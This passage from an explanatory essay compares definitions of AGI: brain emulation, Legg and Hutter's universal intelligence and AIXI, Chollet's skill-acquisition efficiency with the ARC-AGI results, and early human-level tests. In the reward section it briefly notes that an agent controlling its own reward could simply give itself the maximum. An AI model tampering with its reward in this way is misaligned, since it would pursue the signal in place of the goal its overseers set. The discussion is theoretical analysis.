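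In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants expected levels 4 to 6 to be enough. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. Experiments have since made level 4 look doubtful, at least for worms. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a study in which researchers activated neurons one by one and measured the effect across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled differently than expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. A model at level 5 or 6 could include such effects, but it would need data that a connectome does not contain.

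### From worm to human

The table compares four nervous systems. Most of the mapping and simulation figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues, and the fly figures come from UKRI and the MRC laboratory. The mouse and human totals are common estimates.

| | Neurons | Synapses | Mapped | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about 5,000, plus 600 direct electrical junctions | All of it, several times | 136 neurons, crawling towards a chemical |
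| Fruit fly | 166,700 | 124 million | All of it | Whole brain with simplified neurons, a few behaviours |
| Mouse | 70–100 million | hundreds of billions | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | Patches of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | about 86 billion | 100 trillion or more | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 0.00007% of the brain | Networks of nearly human size, not copied from anyone |

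The fly figures cover the brain and nerve cord of a male. An earlier map by the FlyWire project has 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses, but it covers only the brain of a female, so the totals are of little use for comparing the sexes.

The computer in the last row runs as many model neurons as a human brain has, which shows that the hardware is nearly big enough for whole brain emulation. But the model's connections are not those of any person, so it would have none of a person's abilities. The map of real human cortex contains about 16,000 identified cells, of which people have fully checked 104.

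Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron fell from $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images would fill at least two zettabytes, or two trillion gigabytes.

Emulating a brain can remain unfinished long after its wiring is mapped, because emulation is the harder task. The wiring of the worm C. elegans has been public since 1986, but forty years later the best integrated model covers fewer than half of its neurons and one style of movement. This is partly because nobody has yet recorded nearly all of a worm's neurons at once.

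### Whether it would be AGI

An accurate emulation of a person would have every ability that the person has. Any definition based only on abilities must therefore include the emulation if it would include the person.

How accurate the copy must be depends on the definition of AGI, and Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success can be used to compare the requirements. On its third step, the model shows only brain-like activity, such as sleeping and waking patterns. On the fourth, it has the full range of behaviour and learning typical of its species, and on the fifth it is recognisably one individual, with most of that individual's memories and skills. A later step requires it to be able to fill a social role, for example by doing all the tasks of some human job. A human emulation on the fourth step would satisfy the human-level reading of AGI, but one on the third step would not, nor would a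 perfect emulation of a mouse.

Even a perfect copy of a human brain might not meet some definitions of AGI. Sandberg and Bostrom allow an emulation to run at a different speed from the original, but Gubrud's 1997 definition requires a machine to rival the brain in speed. A copy that took a month to answer a question would fail Gubrud's definition, and no employer would want it. Running a copy much faster than the original, by contrast, is a standard route to superintelligence. No single person can do most paid jobs, so to satisfy the economic reading, the builders would have to train many copies for different work or scan many people.

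The objections concern where the intelligence came from. One is that an emulation's builders copy a mind instead of designing one. The broad reading requires a machine built for general intelligence, but someone who copies a brain aims for fidelity, and the generality comes with the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom treat artificial intelligence as a separate technology that might overtake emulation. They see the difference as an advantage for emulation, because its goal is well defined, whereas nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success.

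A related objection is that researchers might build a working emulation without learning anything about intelligence. The Dartmouth applicants hoped to describe intelligence precisely, whereas emulation requires a precise description of neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that one could know all of the brain's parts and their interactions without seeing how they produce intelligence. They doubt that this would quite happen in practice, because the builders need some understanding of function to decide which details matter. A finished emulation would also be an ideal subject for experiments.

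The objection is a poor way to classify machines, though it has some force as a point about science. Anyone who excludes emulations on this ground should also exclude large language models, because engineers did not design the particular skills of those models either and only partly understand how they work.

An emulation is clearly "artificial" if the word refers to how something was made. People call factory-made vanillin artificial even though it is the same molecule as the one in a vanilla pod. The objector can reply that only the program is artificial, since evolution and upbringing produced the intelligence in it. That is a fair description of an emulation, but few definitions of AGI would exclude a system because of where its intelligence came from.

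Gubrud's definition covers emulations that are fast enough, since he wrote that engineers might model such systems on the brain. The definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's preface also covers emulations, since a copied person would have self-understanding, autonomy and the ability to learn. Wang's definition, based on adaptation, fits a copied person as well as it fits the original, although he regards copying the brain's structure as a different project from his own. Measures of success across many environments, or of efficiency in learning, don't depend on where an agent came from. Only the reading that requires a machine *designed* for general intelligence excludes emulations.

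### Copying, designing and mixtures of the two

On the roadmap's scale of detail, a cognitive architecture such as Soar belongs near level 1, where a model needs little computing power but its builders need a theory of what each part of the mind does. Emulation, at levels 4 to 6, needs much less theory but enormous amounts of data and computing power. Either approach may leave out something important, such as a mental function nobody had thought of in an architecture or a chemical that turns out to matter in an emulation. Soar's builders can say what every component is for, whereas the builders of an emulated adult might not know which neurons to change to correct a false belief, even though the emulation would start with decades of knowledge.

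Some proposals combine the two. Sandberg and Bostrom expected partial results from brain mapping to be useful in AI, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that some people hope for AI systems whose basic structure mirrors the brain's. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes another approach, in which researchers will train a model of the human brain on data collected over five years. If such a model matched the brain's responses but not their causes, it would be a simulation in the roadmap's sense.

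The argument from copying does not apply to these mixtures. An exact emulation has the same abilities as the original, so engineers can know what it will be able to do before switching it on. If they replace part of the brain with something they have designed or trained, as Eon did with the fly's legs, they lose that guarantee and have to test the result like any other machine.

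## AGI as the ability to reach goals in many environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. They collected about seventy existing definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). In the longer *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they quoted ten that took a similar view and identified the common features as an individual dealing with its surroundings, some kind of success, and a strong emphasis on learning, which implies that the individual does not fully know its surroundings in advance. They combined these features into an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

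The definition does not refer to people or to how a system works internally. Reasoning, planning and memory matter only for their effects, and a machine might produce the same effects with abilities that people lack. Legg and Hutter would therefore call even an absurdly large table of precomputed answers intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments. They consider understanding and consciousness relevant only if these measurably affect performance.

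### From a sentence to a formula

In each round, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter use rewards because nobody can explain a task to a rat or an unfamiliar machine, but a trainer can teach a rat with food. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

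The agent's score combines its results in every environment:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

- *π* (pi) is the agent, described by the probability that it will take each possible action after any given history.
- *μ* (mu) is one environment. The sum Σ runs over all environments that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance, provided that their total reward never exceeds 1.
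- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

Kolmogorov complexity depends more on a string's pattern than on its length. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string itself can print it. Program length is measured for one chosen computer, called the reference machine.

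Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The weights must be unequal because equal weights on infinitely many environments would not give a meaningful total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward people for using the principle.

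*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Anyone who rejects it needs another way to weight environments, because under the "No Free Lunch" theorems, no method does better than any other when all problems count equally. Legg and Hutter avoid that result only because they weight environments unequally.

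### What the score rewards

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C. A specialist earns all the available reward in A and none in B or C, while a generalist earns half the available reward in each.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.5 |
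| **Score** | | | **0.125** | **about 0.109** |

The specialist scores higher. If we add a second environment of complexity 4, the generalist gains half of 0.0625, which raises its score to about 0.141. This puts it ahead of the specialist, although neither agent has changed.

In the full definition, the list contains every computable environment, which favors the generalist. A specialist can never score more than the weight of its speciality, and a complicated speciality has a tiny weight. Legg and Hutter compare the chess computer Deep Blue with a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions earned rewards after which observations. The learner usually repeats the best action so far and tries a random one a tenth of the time. It would play chess very badly, but it can learn simple regularities in almost any environment, so it scores higher than Deep Blue. An agent that also remembers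 its previous move scores higher still, and one that plans two moves ahead scores higher again, which is the right order for a measure of generality.

But the score combines generality with performance, and it heavily favours simple environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) roughly estimate in *Measuring universal intelligence* that environments of complexity 4 or less could carry about 95 per cent of the weight. An agent that did very well in complex environments but badly in simple ones would get a low score. An agent can therefore get a high score by excelling in a few very simple environments, as the specialist does in the table.

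Simple environments are not always easy. The rules of Go are short, and so is a program that plays it perfectly by trying every possible continuation. No real computer could finish running that program, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a game against this unbeatable opponent counts as fairly simple. A complex environment can also be easy, if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter deliberately weight environments by complexity instead of difficulty, because Occam's razor is about how complicated an explanation is, not how hard it is to act on.

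### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described the agent that maximises this score, which he called AIXI. It works as follows:

1. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives simpler ones more weight, as in the formula.
2. After each observation and reward, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted them well and discards any that ruled them out.
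3. For each action it could take next, it works out how much reward every remaining hypothesis predicts, assuming that it also chooses well later on. It then averages these predictions by weight.
4. It takes the action with the highest average.

In the coin game, a long run of double heads would shift weight towards hypotheses with biased coins, and AIXI would start guessing two.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can carry out these calculations. Wang and Goertzel present Hutter's theory, the basis of the universalist designs, as an alternative to human-level AGI that approaches the goal from above. The match between AIXI and the score is not independent evidence for either, because Legg and Hutter derived the score from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations.

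Both also depend on rewards from outside, which is an awkward way to describe a goal. Legg and Hutter admit that the universe does not provide rewards, and that an agent in control of its own reward could give itself the maximum, as a person might by taking drugs. They suggest that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system to interpret the state of the world. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the theory more flexible by replacing rewards with a general class of utility functions, which are rules for scoring what happens, and shows how to define the best policy for them. The class includes earlier proposals for agents that seek knowledge for its own sake.

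### Whether anyone can measure it

Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Finding an environment's Kolmogorov complexity means ruling out every shorter program, but some of those programs run for ever, and no general method can identify all the ones that do. There are also infinitely many environments to try.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If they defined randomness by a fixed set of checks, someone could construct a sequence that passed every check but still had an obvious pattern. Similarly, defining intelligence by a fixed list of tasks would encourage people to build machines just for those tasks.

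This defends the definition but doesn't explain how to compare two actual machines. Legg and Hutter suggest generating environments at random, running the agent in each, and weighting its results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011) took up the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, where they describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable", so a practical test is not straightforward to build.

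### The anytime test

José Hernández-Orallo had shown in the late 1990s that puzzles can be graded by complexity. His C-test asks people to continue series of letters. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because it interleaves one sequence going up the alphabet with another going down. People's results correlated highly with their scores on a standard IQ test. But continuing a series requires only prediction, and an agent in the world must also act.

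Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore designed an interactive test that examiners could stop at any time and still get a score. They replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a computable version that penalizes slow programs. They excluded environments where the agent's actions eventually stop making any difference. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and the environments are balanced so that an agent acting at random scores 0 on average.

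The test begins at the lowest complexity, with a time limit of about a microsecond, and then repeats these steps:

1. The testing program picks an environment of about the current complexity that the agent has not met before.
2. The agent plays until time runs out, and the program records its average reward.
3. The program adjusts the complexity in proportion to that reward. From complexity 4, a reward of 0.5 raises the level to 5, and a reward of −0.5 lowers it to 3.
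4. The time limit grows by half, whatever the result.

At this rate, the time limit reaches one second after about 34 rounds, which take about two seconds in total, so the test soon slows to a speed at which a person can respond. The final score is the average over all the environments the agent has faced. If an agent fails on purpose to return to easier environments, the negative rewards it collects lower its score.

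One of their environments is a 9-by-9 grid on which two objects, Good and Evil, move in repeating patterns. The agent's reward is higher the closer it is to Good and the further it is from Evil. If it shares a square with Good while Evil is five squares away, its reward is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. When Good always moves left, an agent can do very well by wandering until it lands on Good and then moving left too.

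This test can be computed, and its rising difficulty reduces the influence of the simplest environments. But it is a different measure from the 2007 one, and its results still depend on which class of environments the examiners choose. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also leave open how long it would take to assess a person or an ape reliably. The anYnt project page, *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, describes measuring apes, people and machines on one scale as an ultimate goal.

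### Resources

The 2007 formula gives the same score to a program on a laptop and a warehouse of computers that gets the same results. Wang's definition of intelligence, by contrast, requires limited resources. Legg and Hutter consider this requirement either superfluous or wrong. It is superfluous if every possible machine has limited resources. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a person merely because its brain was smaller.

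The rat is a good example against dividing intelligence by brain size, but it does not show that resources are irrelevant. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that without any limit on computation, building an intelligent system looks much easier than it is, because exhaustive search becomes acceptable. One version of their test counts time and another counts only moves, so examiners can distinguish a slow but capable agent from a poor one.

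MIRI's *What is AGI?* quotes Goertzel as defining general intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments "using limited computational resources". Under this limit, the laptop would rank above the warehouse. Goertzel's definition also asks for complex environments, whereas the 2007 formula gives most weight to simple ones, so the two could rank a pair of agents in opposite orders even if both agents used the same computer. The limit seems worth including in a definition of AGI, because a machine that needed longer than the age of the universe to answer would score highly in theory but have no abilities that anyone could observe.

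The 2007 score partly reflects how efficiently an agent learns from data, because a slow learner misses rewards while it learns. The AI researcher François Chollet objects that the score still measures skill rather than learning.

### The choice of reference machine

The most damaging objection is that the ranking of agents can depend on the computer used to measure complexity. Suppose that on another machine the shortest program for environment A in the table takes 4 bits instead of 3, and the others stay the same. The specialist's score falls to 0.0625 and the generalist's to about 0.078, so the generalist now ranks higher.

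Kolmogorov complexity is partly protected against this. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by using a translation program, so switching machines changes every complexity by at most the length of a translator. An extra 100 bits hardly matter for a program a million bits long. But the formula uses complexity as an exponent, so 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

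Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call the score "entirely subjective" because it depends so heavily on the choice of reference machine. Their proof uses an environment designed to defeat an AIXI built for one particular machine. An agent that starts with the same action as this AIXI never receives any reward, while an agent that starts with any other action receives full reward forever. A different reference machine can be chosen to give this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. On that machine, the AIXI scores at most 0.001, and a trivial program that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also showed that for any computable policy, even doing nothing, some reference machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

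The choice of machine can also make AIXI behave badly. Suppose the machine gives a very high starting weight to a world in which any departure from a fixed routine ends all reward forever. AIXI will then follow the routine as long as it brings a reasonable reward, and will never learn that it could have safely departed from it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the result that a bad choice of machine can prevent AIXI from ever acting optimally, and notes that added exploration can alleviate the problem. Even if exploration improves the agent, its score still depends on which machine is chosen.

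Legg and Hutter had acknowledged this dependence in 2007. They expected the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. The machines in the later proofs are contrived, but it is hard to say exactly what makes a machine contrived. One attempt to identify the most natural machines was based on how easily other machines could imitate them, but the calculation had no stable solution. Another idea is to accept only machines with short translators to and from a trusted machine, but someone still has to choose the trusted machine.

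In practice, choosing a reference machine is like choosing the questions for an ordinary exam. If one agent outscored another with each of several common programming languages as the reference machine, that would still be good evidence that it was more general. But the comparison would depend on human choices, which Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid.

### All possible worlds and the one we live in

No agent will face all computable environments. Wang and Goertzel ask only that general intelligence apply to various environments, "though not necessarily all possible" ones. Known physics appears to be computable, so Legg and Hutter's sum would include the real world. But the real world may have very little weight in the sum, so an agent could perform superbly there and still score low.

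*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, suggests that anyone who finds the set of environments too broad could restrict it to tasks of "current and future human interest", or keep the full set and give such tasks more weight. A strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. Either change would make the measure more relevant to people but less independent of them, and that independence was the reason for having the measure.

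The score also sets no threshold for AGI. It ranks agents from the weakest learner to AIXI. Genewein and colleagues, who include the inventors of the measure, use this ranking as the theoretical background for a scale that runs from AGI through superintelligence to AIXI. They say they do not use the score literally, and they base their threshold for AGI on human performance, placing it at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks.

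It is also unclear how to place a large language model on the scale. Because AIXI is a method of learning, Genewein and colleagues argue that it should be compared with a model's design and training procedure together, not with the finished model. Comparing it with a finished model would require giving AIXI the same training data first. Specialised methods might still beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but AIXI would eventually overtake them as the tests became broader.

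It is also unknown where people fall on the scale. Legg and Hutter expected a person to do well in extremely simple environments, but noted that much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses. They thought people might not score much higher than some machine-learning programs of 2007.

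## AGI as efficiency in learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gains for the knowledge it starts with and the experience it receives. He argued that developers can give a machine almost any level of skill at a task, either through enormous amounts of practice or by building in what they already know. The machine's skill is then little evidence of how it would handle something new. On this definition, an AGI could learn any skill that a person can, about as efficiently as a person does.

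Skill is good evidence of intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with a general ability that could also have helped them learn many other things. A chess program's strength, however, may come entirely from its programmers' knowledge. Chollet uses this difference to explain the "AI effect", the old complaint that critics stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. He thinks the critics have a point, because the intelligence belonged to the researchers who produced the program, not to the program itself. He concludes that the only skill that demonstrates intelligence is the ability to learn many new skills.

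Goertzel and Pennachin had also required an AGI to learn, and Wang had defined intelligence as adaptation. Chollet added a measure of how much prior knowledge and experience a system needs to learn new skills.

### The formula and two learners

In simplified form, Chollet's measure is

intelligence = average over tasks of *GD* / (*P* + *E*)

- *GD* is generalisation difficulty, or how far the test goes beyond what the training material covers. It runs from 0, when the simplest solution to the training examples also handles the test, to 1, when that solution is no help at all.
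- *P* stands for priors, the relevant knowledge that the system has at the start, including anything its builders put in.
- *E* is experience, the relevant new information that it receives while learning.

Suppose that two programs learn to spot faulty parts on a production line and end up equally accurate. One needs 10 labelled photographs and the other needs 10,000. To keep the sums easy, let us count priors in photographs too, and say that each program started with knowledge worth 10 of them. If the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both, their scores on this task are:

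fast learner: 0.5 / (10 + 10) = 0.025
slow learner: 0.5 / (10 + 10,000) ≈ 0.00005

The two programs would score the same on an accuracy test, but the first scores about 500 times higher under the formula. If programmers had instead built knowledge worth 10,000 photographs into the first program, its score would be 0.5 / (10,000 + 10), the same as the second program's.

The example probably understates the gap, because 10,000 photographs would show more of the possible faults than 10 would, and so require less generalisation. A program trained on every possible case would have a generalisation difficulty of 0 and would score 0, however accurate it was.

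Chollet's full version also weights tasks by their value and averages over different courses of training. It measures all three quantities by the lengths of the shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter did with their environments, so nobody can calculate this score exactly either.

Some critics think the definition leaves out too much. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) points out that a trained system that has stopped learning has zero acquisition efficiency over that period, but not zero intelligence, and it proposes a separate measure for what the system has already learned. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Chollet would call a trained system's fixed abilities skill rather than intelligence. This difference in labels affects what counts as AGI,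 because a machine that performed every existing job superbly but could never learn another would not qualify under his definition.

### Puzzles with unstated rules

Chollet's practical substitute for the formula was to keep priors and experience roughly equal for everyone and compare skill. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and one new grid. The solver must work out the rule from the pairs and apply it to the new grid, getting every cell of the result correct.

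In one puzzle, crooked green lines run across a black grid. In the "after" grids, every black area that the green lines completely enclose has turned yellow, and nothing else has changed. A solver has to notice that enclosure matters, and that an outline with a gap encloses nothing. This takes only ideas that people acquire very early, such as object, inside, outside and number, and no language or schooling. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the official scores come from puzzles that the organisers keep private, so memorising answers doesn't help.

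The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests and an annual contest, has released two further versions. ARC Prize (2025) introduced ARC-AGI-2 that March, with the same format but harder puzzles, many of which combine several rules or apply a rule differently depending on context. Two people had scored 97 and 98 per cent on the first version's private puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two solved it. This standard is looser than it sounds, because a puzzle that eight out of ten people failed would meet it.

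ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player gets a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours and a set of permitted actions. The player is given no rules or stated goal, and has to find out by acting which shapes are objects, what the actions do and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

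The score also changed, and now compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people needed on their first attempt. A score of 100 per cent means the system finished every level in no more actions than the human baseline. This is closer to Chollet's formula than a count of solved puzzles is, because each action is a unit of experience.

A language model can learn a game in this way without any change to its network. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system that tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files, which it consults during the game. It scored 75.56 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard with a single graphics card and no internet access.

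### How the scores rose

Language models did poorly on the first version of ARC-AGI until the arrival of systems that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o3. ARC Prize thinks the test was probably the first to identify that breakthrough precisely, according to The Decoder. By early 2026 the best models scored above 96 per cent on it.

The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. That December, ARC Prize reported scores of 37.6 per cent for the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent for a system that the company Poetiq had built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the contest a year later with 91.25 per cent, and three other teams passed 85 per cent.

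Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from near zero to near 100 per cent in about six months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 per cent under the foundation's standard conditions, and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that keeps the model's reasoning between requests. In the table, the first two rows come from Zeng and colleagues, the Claude Opus 5 figure from Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), the GPT-6 Astra row from ARC Prize, and the rest from Faisal.

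| Model | Date | Standard harness | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March 2026 | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.78% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | by September 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | by December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | by December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

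### What the two set-ups measure

A game can last for hundreds of moves, so the harness has to determine what the model remembers. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. All models get the same minimal interface, which makes their scores comparable, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should succeed under these conditions. The adapter instead uses the memory features the model's maker designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses it when the record grows long. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a threefold gain for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same two features.

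With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every reasoning setting. Under the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent. So the standard score seems to depend heavily on how well a model takes notes, as well as how well it works out rules. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI quoted only the adapter score of 99.9 per cent and left out the standard score, which allows a fair comparison with other companies' models. But the adapter score is arguably better evidence of skill-acquisition efficiency, because the human players kept their memories between moves and a model can't learn from experience that its software has discarded.

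The adapter also adds no knowledge of the games, but other kinds of help do. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, describes how Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96 per cent on the published games by learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. Chollet would count those manuals as priors, so whatever they added to the score does not reflect efficient learning. Zeng and colleagues' harness is harder to classify. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan. With this help, Claude models reached 99 per cent on the published games. The harness contains no facts about any game, but it does include a method of learning supplied by people.

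The most striking result for Chollet's definition is how few actions Astra needed. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. With the adapter and its longest reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra tracked the games in its own dense shorthand, recording positions, lengths of moving parts and planned sequences of moves.

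The comparison covers only experience. Astra's run with the adapter at that setting cost $17,332, while human players received about $13 per game attempted, plus a bonus for finishing. Chollet treats efficiency in computation, time and energy separately from the main formula, so a system can learn from very little experience and still use a lot of computation, time or energy.

### Why a perfect score does not prove AGI

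When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this after Astra's result. Its reason is that the games are small and closed. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite goal, whereas much of what people learn to do has neither property. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the result impressive but expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He thought the key question was how robust Astra's models of unfamiliar situations would be.

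The foundation's definition also makes it hard to prove that AGI has arrived. In 2025 the foundation described AGI as the point at which nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Finding one such task shows that AGI has not arrived, but when AI passes a test, people still have to look for other tasks it might fail. How long they should search before concluding that none exist is a matter of judgement.

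ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans to launch in early 2027, is meant to test invention, which means creating new ideas rather than applying known ones. This could conflict with the original principle. Most people can see that an enclosed area has turned yellow, but far fewer can produce a new idea on demand. A test that most people fail would no longer measure a gap between machines and ordinary people.

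### Whether the tests cover too little

Chollet described the original puzzles as a measure of *fluid* intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Psychologists distinguish this from crystallised intelligence, accumulated knowledge and skill. The tests exclude most crystallised intelligence by design, and they also don't cover conversation, physical dexterity or understanding other people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one kind of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for such puzzles.

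There is some evidence for this worry. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde reported training a small network from scratch for an hour and a half on one graphics card and beating many large language models on ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles. The network can do nothing else, so a very narrow system can get a respectable score on ARC-AGI-1, even though every puzzle has a different rule.

However, the models that do best on ARC-AGI-3 are also good at tasks that have little to do with coloured grids. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team sees the same abilities, such as choosing goals, planning and exploring, behind recent AI proofs in mathematics. That makes it unlikely that these models have learned only a trick for games. But in both mathematics and the games, a machine can check whether an attempt has succeeded, so neither kind of result is much evidence of how well the models would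 do at work in which success is hard to recognise.

The definition of AGI as skill-acquisition efficiency is broader than any of these tests. It also applies to learning to calm a frightened child or run a shop. But nobody has built a comparable test for such skills, one that holds starting knowledge constant and measures how much experience each learner needs.

### Learning from less data

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach similarly argues that a general mind should learn from far less data than today's models need. Developers train large language models on trillions of words, whereas a child hears perhaps a hundred million before adolescence. ARC-AGI-3, however, counts only the experience a model gains from the first move of each game, so it does not lower a model's score for earlier training.

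One reply is that people don't start from nothing either. Evolution shaped their brains, and the adults who set the human baseline had decades of experience, which for many of them must have included video games. Chollet's formula would count this background against both people and models, but only the part relevant to the task. Most of a language model's training text is irrelevant to a maze with guards, but some of it is relevant, including descriptions of thousands of other games, and nobody knows how to quantify that part.

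Whether Bach's demand belongs in the definition depends on what one wants to know. An employer who needs a machine to learn an unfamiliar job cares how quickly it will learn from now on, and Astra's results are good evidence about that, at least for small closed worlds. Someone who wants to know whether engineers have reproduced the way a mind develops has to count all the training a system has received, and by that standard the results are much weaker. Vakde considers ARC still unsolved, excluding language models and systems trained on large quantities of artificial puzzles, and his own network scored only 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. A 76-million-parameter network, also trained from scratch, has since reached 35.69 per cent on that test's public leaderboard, according to Faisal. These small networks come closest to what Bach asks for in their use of data, but they are also among the narrowest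 systems to take the tests.

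## AGI as human-level cognition

Chollet's definition concerns how efficiently a machine learns. Human-level definitions instead concern what the machine can do once it has learned. An AGI in this sense matches people across the range of their cognitive abilities, but it is difficult to specify which people and which abilities. Early proposals used one demanding task that people can do as the test. The main recent proposals measure many abilities separately and compare each with human results.

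### Tests with a single task

The best-known early proposal is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. From 1990 Hugh Loebner offered $100,000 for the first program to pass a harder version. According to MIRI, the program would probably have to fool half the judges in thirty minutes of free conversation and interpret sounds and images. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) object in *Position* that in practice the game often shows how easy people are to fool, and add that language models could already pass some versions.

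MIRI ranks the game as the easiest of four tests, followed by the coffee test from the 2012 roadmap and then Goertzel's robot college student test. Goertzel would accept that AGI had arrived once a robot enrolled at a university, took classes the way people do, and earned its degree. Nilsson's employment test, which MIRI considers the hardest, belongs to the economic reading.

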